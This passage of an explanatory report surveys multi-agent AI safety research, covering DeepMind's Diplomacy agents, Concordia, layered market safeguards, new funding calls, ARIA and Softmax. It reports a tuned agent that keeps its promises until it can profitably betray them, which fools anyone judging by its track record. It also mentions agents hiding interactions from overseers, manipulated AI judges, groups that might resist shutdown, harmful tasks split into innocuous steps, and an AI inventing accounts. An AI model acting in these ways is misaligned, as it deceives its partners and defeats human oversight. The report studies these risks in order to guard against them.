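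The agents judged a possible deal by simulating the next turn and estimating how the deal would change each side's chance of winning. They looked for deals with a large product of the two sides' gains. If two players each have a 10% chance of winning without a deal, a deal that raises their chances to 14% and 11% gives gains of 4 points and 1 point, and the product is 4. A deal that raises both chances to 12.5% has the same total gain, but the product is 6.25. The agents would prefer the second deal because its gains are more even.

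When the agents had to keep their deals, those that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.5 times as often as those that could make no deals. The researchers then let some agents break their deals. One that broke deals and planned its moves assuming everyone else would be honest won two to three times as often as the honest agents.

One defence was to refuse any further deals with a cheat. A stronger one was to punish the cheat for the rest of the game. A punishing agent chose the move that maximised its own chance of winning minus the cheat's. For example, suppose one move would give the agent a 20% chance and the cheat 25%, while another would give them 18% and 15%. The agent would choose the second move, lowering its own chance by 2 percentage points to lower the cheat's by 10. When most of the players punished cheating this way, agents that cheated whenever it helped them won much less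 often than the others.

Finally, the researchers tuned a cheating agent to do as well as possible against six punishing agents. It learnt to keep at least 99.7% of its agreements and to break them only when it had a lot to gain and the others were too weak to retaliate. When the agreements were promises not to attack, it broke them on average around turn 82 of a game that lasted about 101 turns. It won just over half of the games in which it cheated, but because it cheated in few games, it won only 1.7% more often than the punishing agents overall.

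Punishment made almost all the agreements reliable, but a good record did not show that an agent could be trusted. Before turn 82, the tuned cheat's record was usually perfectly honest. A company that looked only at how often its AI system kept promises could also mistake a cheat for an honest agent, especially if it tested the system in situations where cheating would bring no benefit.

Punishing others also leaves an agent worse off, so agents that keep learning might stop doing it. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) suggested that cooperation might need more support, such as repeated games against the same opponents or a reputation system.

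### Concordia

Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) released Concordia, free software for simulating a world in which language models play characters who can argue, gossip and make promises in ordinary English. They described it in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space using Concordia*.

Language models play both the characters and the game master, who decides what happens. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a village will overfish its lobsters. A turn might go like this:

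1. The software searches the memory of a character, Maria, and finds that her boat needs repairs and that last year's catch was poor.
2. A language model uses these memories to answer questions about what sort of situation this is, what sort of person Maria is and what such a person would do. It writes: "Maria sets ten extra traps after dark."
3. The game master checks whether Maria has ten traps and decides what she catches.
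4. It updates the numbers the researcher wants to track, such as the lobsters left in the bay and the money Maria has.
5. It tells the other characters only what they could have noticed. If a neighbour saw her boat, the neighbour's next action may be to tell everyone.

Ordinary computer code can handle the tracked numbers, since a language model could easily get them wrong. The code can then stop Maria from spending money she doesn't have.

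Researchers could now study questions that were hard to study with Melting Pot, whose agents could do little more than move around and fire beams at each other. Using examples that came with the software, they could study whether a smear campaign changes the result of a small-town election, or how neighbours settle a dispute over damaged property. The characters also don't need a reward for each action, so researchers can use them to study people who act out of habit or a sense of what is proper.

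The change made other questions harder to answer. Melting Pot's agents learnt from the results of their actions, so researchers could watch selfishness or a division of labour develop during training. Concordia's characters start with what the language model learnt from human writing. That includes many articles about the prisoner's dilemma, so a model may recognise the game and repeat text from its training data. Vezhnevets and colleagues warned about this problem, and also that a model may portray a stereotype of a group instead of how its members really behave, and that its answers may change with small changes in wording.

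This is a serious problem when predicting what a real fishing village will do, but it matters less when studying how AI negotiators will behave, because those negotiators will also be language models trained on the same articles. Even then, the game master can make mistakes, and an AI system may detect that it is in a simulation.

### Version 2.0

The first version already built the game master from separate parts, in much the same way as the characters. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version with parts that are easier to swap and reuse, so researchers can often put together a new character or game master without programming new parts. One part might store memories and another might make plans. A character can also be a company or a court.

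This makes it easier to find out why an agent fails. If a negotiator keeps missing good deals, a researcher can replace only the part that makes its plans and run the negotiation again. Agents can take turns, as in a conversation, or all act at once, as in a market.

Vezhnevets and colleagues described three kinds of user: those who want a fair test of AI systems, those who want a good story, and those who want a realistic model of society. They thought the software could serve all three, but that a single simulation could not. For instance, a game master that bends the rules to improve the story would make a test unfair. Their main example of using the software for testing was the Concordia Contest.

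Most other studies using Concordia are about social behaviour. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) compared Concordia characters with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in simulated economies under different systems of government. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) used Concordia to study how well language models reason about what others think. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used it to recreate psychology experiments about how people change their minds. These studies show that the software is useful to researchers, but not that it has made any AI product safer.

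### How many people did this work?

DeepMind doesn't publish the size or budget of its cooperation research, so author lists are the best guide. Five people (Leibo, Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán, Alexander Vezhnevets, John Agapiou and Jayd Matyas) worked on both versions of Melting Pot and on the first version of Concordia. The second Melting Pot paper had 17 authors, 15 of them at DeepMind. The first Concordia paper had ten, including six at DeepMind and three at Google Research.

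Only one of the Diplomacy study's eight authors, Graepel, had also been an author on Melting Pot. This suggests that the company had at least two groups working on cooperation, with a few people in common, though it is weak evidence of who managed the groups or how much of their time members spent on this work.

A small group at DeepMind may have cost as much as the Cooperative AI Foundation, which spent £2.35 million in 2023, including its grants. If ten people worked full-time and each cost £300,000 a year, they would cost £3 million a year before any spending on computers.

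Graepel had probably left DeepMind by December 2022, since the Diplomacy paper lists Altos Labs among its authors' employers. He led computing and AI work at Altos, a company that tries to reverse disease by rejuvenating cells. By October 2025 he was back at DeepMind, leading its team on post-AGI futures. Norman and Hammond described cooperation between AI agents as central to his research, but did not say whether his new team would study it.

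### Could general intelligence emerge from a crowd?

DeepMind's most direct treatment of multi-agent safety was *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), in which Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argued that the first artificial general intelligence might be a network of many less capable agents. Of the five authors, only Simon Osindero had worked on either of the main Concordia papers, and none had been an author on Melting Pot or the Diplomacy study.

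Tomašev and colleagues gave the example of a financial report that no single agent can write. One agent divides up the work, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent puts the report together. If enough agents can find and hire each other, together they might eventually be able to do any task that people can do. The researchers called this "patchwork AGI".

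They expected this because the best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will often use a cheaper specialist model. Communication standards for agents make these specialists easier to combine.

A company can test a single model before releasing it. Patchwork AGI would be hard to test this way because it would be a network of agents that nobody releases as a whole. The agents may belong to hundreds of companies, and the network could become dangerous without any company changing its own agent. There might also be no clear moment when the network became generally intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues suggested watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members could solve alone.

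Part of their evidence soon became outdated. They wrote that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. By late 2026, the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress makes it more likely that a single system will reach general intelligence first, but there is still an economic reason to use many agents, and letting them deal with each other still carries risks.

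### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues proposed that agents trade with each other in controlled markets. They described four layers of safeguards because they did not expect any single layer to be enough.

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Rules of the market | Monitored gateways to the outside world; an identity for each agent that leads back to its legal owner; automatic pauses when activity surges |
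| Standards for each agent | Resistance to malicious instructions; a reliable way to switch the agent off |
| Monitoring | Trained human overseers who can intervene; searches for tightly connected groups of agents |
| Regulation | Legal liability for harm done by groups of agents; insurance; taxes on dangerous concentrations of computing power |

One of the market rules would help with broken promises like those in Diplomacy. An agent would pay a deposit before taking on an important task and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that it had misbehaved. Suppose an agent could make £1,000 by cheating and would keep the money even if caught. If the overseer catches half of all cheats, a deposit of more than £2,000 makes cheating unprofitable on average. Punishing a cheat would also cost the victim nothing, and the victim might even receive the deposit, whereas agents in Diplomacy had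 to harm their own chances to punish one.

This works only if the overseer is competent and hard to fool. Tomašev and colleagues recognised that AI systems acting as judges could be manipulated. They also expected human checks to fail if there were too many transactions to review.

The benefit of using several layers depends on their failing for different reasons. If each of four layers stops 90% of dangerous actions and their failures are unrelated, only one dangerous action in 10,000 will get through, but if they all miss the same 10%, one in ten will. Such shared failures could easily happen if the agents, judges and monitors all ran on the same language model. Copies of one model are more likely to share a blind spot, though Tomašev and colleagues saw an advantage in using them as agents because they are less likely to work against each other.

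It is also unclear why companies would join such a market. Safety checks take time and money, so agents outside the market could be faster and cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues suggested certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but said this remained a hard problem. Governments could make the rules compulsory, but many would have to agree because agents do business across borders.

The plan is for large future networks rather than today's agents. It lists things to build and test, some of which researchers could try on a small scale now. For instance, they could use Concordia to simulate a market with deposits and check whether the deposits make language models cheat less.

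### Does any of this affect Google's own products?

There is no clear public evidence that DeepMind's cooperation research has changed how Google tests or releases its AI agents. The papers on Melting Pot, Concordia and Diplomacy don't report that Google delayed or altered a product because of their results. Vezhnevets and colleagues proposed using simulated people to test assistants such as Bard, then Google's chatbot. Google may have run such tests privately.

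One aim of Melting Pot was to influence how AI is developed. Agapiou and colleagues complained that researchers who make AI more capable often consider its effects on society only after they have built it. They hoped Melting Pot would let those researchers study the effects earlier, in simulated societies.

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which announced the company's share in the $10 million joint funding call, stated that most safety evaluations still look at models in isolation. It also said that researchers lack the tools to predict, measure and monitor what large groups of agents will do. It did not say whether Google's own evaluations were any different.

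Google could settle the question by publishing results for its own agents. When it releases a new model, it could report how well the model bargains with copies of itself and with other companies' models, how often it breaks promises when nobody can punish it, and how the other agents fare.

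## Who else has taken up or paid for multi-agent safety?

On 11 June 2026, four funders offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, the clearest sign of wider support for the field. They were Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Schmidt Sciences is the research charity of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his wife Wendy. ARIA is a British government body that pays for ambitious research. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supported the funding call.

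Researchers could ask for up to $300,000 for a pilot study or other small project, or $300,000 to $1 million for a larger one. Projects last one or two years. At the maximum grant sizes, the money would pay for ten large projects or 33 small ones.

In Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funders wrote that a single organisation still controls all the agents in most current systems, but that agents with different owners are beginning to interact. They argued that checking each model separately will not be enough, and that market forces will solve only some of the resulting problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's guidelines therefore required applicants to show why businesses were unlikely to do the work themselves. Google DeepMind said that large groups of agents might, for example, cause an unpredictable burst of economic activity.

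### Four areas of research

The funders stressed realistic test environments, because without them researchers cannot easily compare results in the other areas. They want many of the best current models to interact for long periods, with tools, memories and limited budgets. If 1,000 agents each used $10 of computing a day, a month's run would cost $300,000, as much as an entire small grant. In *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, the Cooperative AI Foundation suggested cutting costs by using smaller models trained to imitate the best ones. However, these smaller models might lack the behaviour that makes the originals dangerous.

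Research on the science of agent networks covers how a group can behave differently from its members. For instance, a criminal might split a dangerous task into steps that each look harmless. Agents that would all refuse the whole task could then complete it together, and testing any one of them would reveal nothing wrong. The funders also want to know whether groups might resist shutdown or develop hidden ways of communicating.

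Infrastructure here means the systems that let agents check who they are dealing with and rely on each other's promises. Human reputations work partly because people cannot easily become someone else. Suppose an agent can make £1,000 by cheating, and its owner can then set up a copy under a new name for £5. A bad reputation will hardly deter the owner unless others can trace both names to the same person.

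The funders prefer to strengthen existing systems because businesses are reluctant to leave a standard that everyone else uses. They wrote that such standards tend to put usefulness before security. Their example is A2A, a standard for communication between agents that Google introduced in 2025 and is now helping to pay others to scrutinise.

Oversight covers ways to detect collusion, trace a failure to the agents that caused it, and stabilise a network that is going out of control, perhaps by limiting how often agents can act. The funders ruled out solutions that need one overseer with power over every agent.

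The funders also ruled out "toy systems", such as simple auctions and repeated games with small payoff tables, unless applicants could explain how the results would extend to realistic language-model agents. They excluded AI that helps people cooperate with each other, which has been part of cooperative AI from the start. Some projects the Cooperative AI Foundation paid for earlier would have been hard to fund under these rules, including Carnegie Mellon's theory of simulated players and Harvard's work on humanitarian negotiations.

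A drawback of insisting on realism is that researchers will have little real behaviour to compare their simulations with, because networks of agents with many owners are only starting to appear, according to the funders. A simple game is unrealistic too, but other people can work out exactly why it gave the result it did.

### Who is paying for it?

The call's published terms do not give each funder's share. One or more of the funders will support each chosen project and can add their own conditions, so they may pay for projects separately. Schmidt Sciences manages the applications. It normally pays for one year at a time and decides whether to fund the next after reviewing progress.

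The Cooperative AI Foundation expected to name the winners in autumn 2026, but there was no sign of an announcement by early December.

Ten million dollars is a lot for this field. The foundation's 17 published grants from 2021 to July 2025 total $3.7 million, and it committed £1.03 million (about $1.3 million) in 2024. Some of the $10 million presumably comes from the foundation itself, though, so not all of it is new money.

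According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, the next fellows will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but nothing for tuition or living costs. In the previous round, some fellows could get up to $40,000 a year.

### ARIA's experimental economy

ARIA's own programme on trust between agents has a budget of nearly £50 million, about six times the size of the joint call. The programme's director, Alex Obadia, co-founded Flashbots, a company that builds software for the Ethereum blockchain.

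The programme began from a more hopeful idea than the 2020 agendas did. In *Scaling Trust*, ARIA argued that AI agents could make it much cheaper for people to find each other, negotiate and enforce agreements. The agents would have to be capable, loyal to their users, and able to deal with others whose aims differ. ARIA chose to work on the last because the AI industry already concentrates on the first two. It believes researchers can make progress on coordination even with agents that are "stupid" and "misaligned".

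Its main tools are cryptography and secure hardware. In one of ARIA's examples, two negotiating agents put private information into a device that erases it if they fail to agree. In 2019, Clifton identified private information as one of the obstacles to bargaining. Such a device would reduce this obstacle but not remove it.

The device keeps the buyer's and seller's figures private, but it cannot stop them from entering false ones. Suppose the buyer would pay up to £100, the seller would accept as little as £60, and the device sets the price halfway between the figures they enter. If both are honest, the price is £80. If the buyer enters £70 instead, the price falls to £65. But if the seller also bluffs and enters £90, there is no deal, even though each would have gained £20 if both had been honest.

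Some of these tools could also make oversight harder. ARIA says one advantage AI agents have over people is that they can hide the true nature of an interaction from overseers. The joint call, which ARIA helps to fund, covers research on ways to detect this.

ARIA plans to test AI agents in the Arena, a physical site in Britain where the agents will run small organisations that trade with each other, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, and ARIA will reward others for finding weaknesses. ARIA cites an Anthropic experiment in which an AI running a vending machine resisted unsafe requests but invented accounts and gave too many discounts.

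The Arena somewhat resembles the game that Encultured AI planned, but ARIA can offer prizes instead of having to attract paying players. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) put the Arena contract at up to £10 million over up to three years. ARIA originally planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027. Meanwhile, it is funding software and theory with grants of £100,000 to £3 million per team, and it plans to support three research centres. It is too early to judge the programme by its results.

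### Softmax and the good teammate

Softmax, a San Francisco company, studies how AI agents learn to work together in shared games. Emmett Shear, who founded the video site Twitch and was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, started it with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. The company had ten people when it launched in 2025, according to *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup focused on "Organic Alignment"*.

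Softmax's *Who we are* page now lists 23 people, including Shear and Bloomin, while Goldstein has moved to the board. The company describes its backers only as a small group of individuals and organisations and does not publish how much they contributed. One board member founded Lionheart Ventures, an investment firm.

Shear contrasts "organic alignment" with the usual approach, in which a company steers and controls its AI. He wants agents to find their own roles in a larger whole, as cells do in a body or people in a team. In a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*, he argued that AI should come to care about people and be able to refuse harmful requests. Goldstein had worked in the lab of Michael Levin, the biologist whose research on cells also influenced Encultured AI.

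A reader of the launch post asked why Softmax's approach would produce deeper cooperation than ordinary training. An agent may cooperate because it cares about others or because cooperation earns points, and the difference may not show until cheating would earn more. Softmax's first benchmark could not settle the question.

Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes its first game, in which agents gather resources for a colony and defend it against a hostile swarm. They can communicate only by moving and by displaying symbols such as a heart. Each team has one score, and Softmax assigns agents to teams at random to find out which ones improve their teams' results. If all teams average 60 points but those with a particular agent average 70, that agent is probably a good teammate, because random assignment over many games should give it partners about as good as anyone else's. Teammates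 who share a score cannot gain by cheating each other, so the game left out mixed motives, as did the cooking experiments at Berkeley. Softmax planned to add human players and several groups with different goals later.

Softmax had withdrawn the software by the end of May 2026. According to a notice on PyPI, the public index where Softmax distributed it, parts depended on infrastructure that no longer exists (*cogames*, 2026). Softmax now runs leagues in which people and their coding agents build players for many different games. Ranking players against each other may bring back the problem the Cooperative AI Foundation has warned about, where a player can rise by hurting a rival.

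Softmax's *Essays and research* had eight entries by October 2026. Most set out ideas rather than experimental results, so organic alignment is still mainly a hypothesis.

### The Prague group

Jan Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague, which studies systems made up of many people and AIs. He wrote the group's best-known work, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), with five others. One of them, David Krueger, had also written the 2020 research agenda ARCHES with Andrew Critch.

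*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people might lose control without any AI seizing it. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to treat people well. That reason weakens as AI takes over the work. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens and could ignore them, and the companies could spend some of their profits on preserving that arrangement.

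This account is close to Critch's account of industrial dehumanisation, and both depend on people failing to act in time. But this one covers governments and culture more, and does not depend on a minority who welcome human extinction.

Shallow Review, a regular survey of technical AI safety, added a section called "Multi-agent first" in 2025. The survey's entry *Aligning what?*, which covers Kulveit, Softmax and several others, gives an estimate of 5 to 10 full-time staff. That can only be a rough guide, since Softmax alone now lists 23 people.

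Many of the other names are familiar, so some of the apparent growth comes from people and donors who were already involved. Shallow Review's *Theory for aligning multiple AIs* lists Lewis Hammond, Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld alongside Kulveit and Softmax. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* names Gillian Hadfield, the chair of the Cooperative AI Foundation, under work on basing AI's values on a social contract, and lists DeepMind and Macroscopic Ventures as its funders.

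### Did language-model agents draw the newcomers in?

The funders of the joint call said that three recent documents had inspired them: DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety", ARIA's programme plan, and the foundation's report on multi-agent risks. They also cited all three agendas from 2019 and 2020 as earlier work.

Some of the funders' questions closely resemble those in Clifton's agenda, such as how agents can make binding promises that take effect only if the other side makes a matching one. The funders want answers more urgently because businesses are now using agents.

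ARIA also gave the growing ability of agents as a reason, along with advances in robots and cryptography. Softmax is a less clear case. Shear mainly objected to how companies try to control AI, but Softmax's move to games for coding agents follows the spread of such agents.

The start-up investor Y Combinator took up the subject because of what agents were already doing. Its *Agents in Games* (2026) cites swarms of a thousand agents that had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, and a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Y Combinator and Olam Labs, which builds environments for testing groups of agents, ran their experiments in existing games, as a reader had advised Encultured AI to do in 2022.

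In one experiment, 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in Minecraft after being told to build a thriving civilisation. They cut down almost every tree within reach in the first 90 seconds. They then lived in crowded shelters and rationed food, under a government with permits and written rules. Their leader was the agent whose name came first in the directory. The agents sent each other about 5,900 messages.

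Testing a single agent would not have shown how the group would choose a leader. But all 50 agents had the same goal and worked for the same experimenters, so they did not face the problem that the two companies' negotiators did. The spread of agents has brought more people to multi-agent research, but some of them study teamwork rather than conflict.

### Should it wait until single systems are safe?

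Many alignment researchers think multi-agent problems are real but that alignment should come first. They argue that if AI systems do not do what their owners want, greater skill at cooperation may only help them work together against people. If the systems do what their owners want, the owners can ask them for help with bargaining, treaties and laws, and may get better answers than researchers can offer today. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, made a similar argument in 2021 when discussing Critch's story of automated companies that stop serving people.

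But some safeguards, such as the deposits in DeepMind's plan for agent markets, work even on misaligned systems. This supports ARIA's decision to work on coordination separately.

The sceptics also assume that good advice will come in time and that people will be able to act on it. An aligned adviser could tell each of the two companies at the start of this history that a coin toss is better than a deadlock, but each would still need a way to bind itself to the result, and someone has to build the systems that make this possible. Businesses are already adopting such systems, and the funders of the joint call expect them to become hard to replace. This expected difficulty is the best reply to the sceptics, because it is a reason to do some of the work before better AI can help.

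The reply is stronger for some research than for the rest. Standards for identity and communication get harder to change as more businesses adopt them, whereas a theorem about bargaining can be proved in ten years' time, when an AI may be able to do it with less effort.

A funder can support more than one kind of safety research. Schmidt Sciences also funds research on why training leaves models with goals their developers did not intend, according to its request for proposals on the *Science of Trustworthy AI*. Bariach and Law (2026) argued in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that building well-behaved models is not enough, because safety will also depend on the world those models share.

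The best way to divide the money depends partly on how many people already work on each problem. Suppose failed alignment is ten times as dangerous as multi-agent failure but has twenty times as many researchers. If the value of adding a researcher is proportional to the problem's danger divided by the number of people already working on it, one more researcher would do twice as much good in multi-agent safety as in alignment.

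A sceptic could accept this arithmetic but object that multi-agent research removes less of the danger, perhaps because findings about today's agents will not apply to much more capable ones. Researchers could begin to test that objection by repeating their experiments with each new generation of models.
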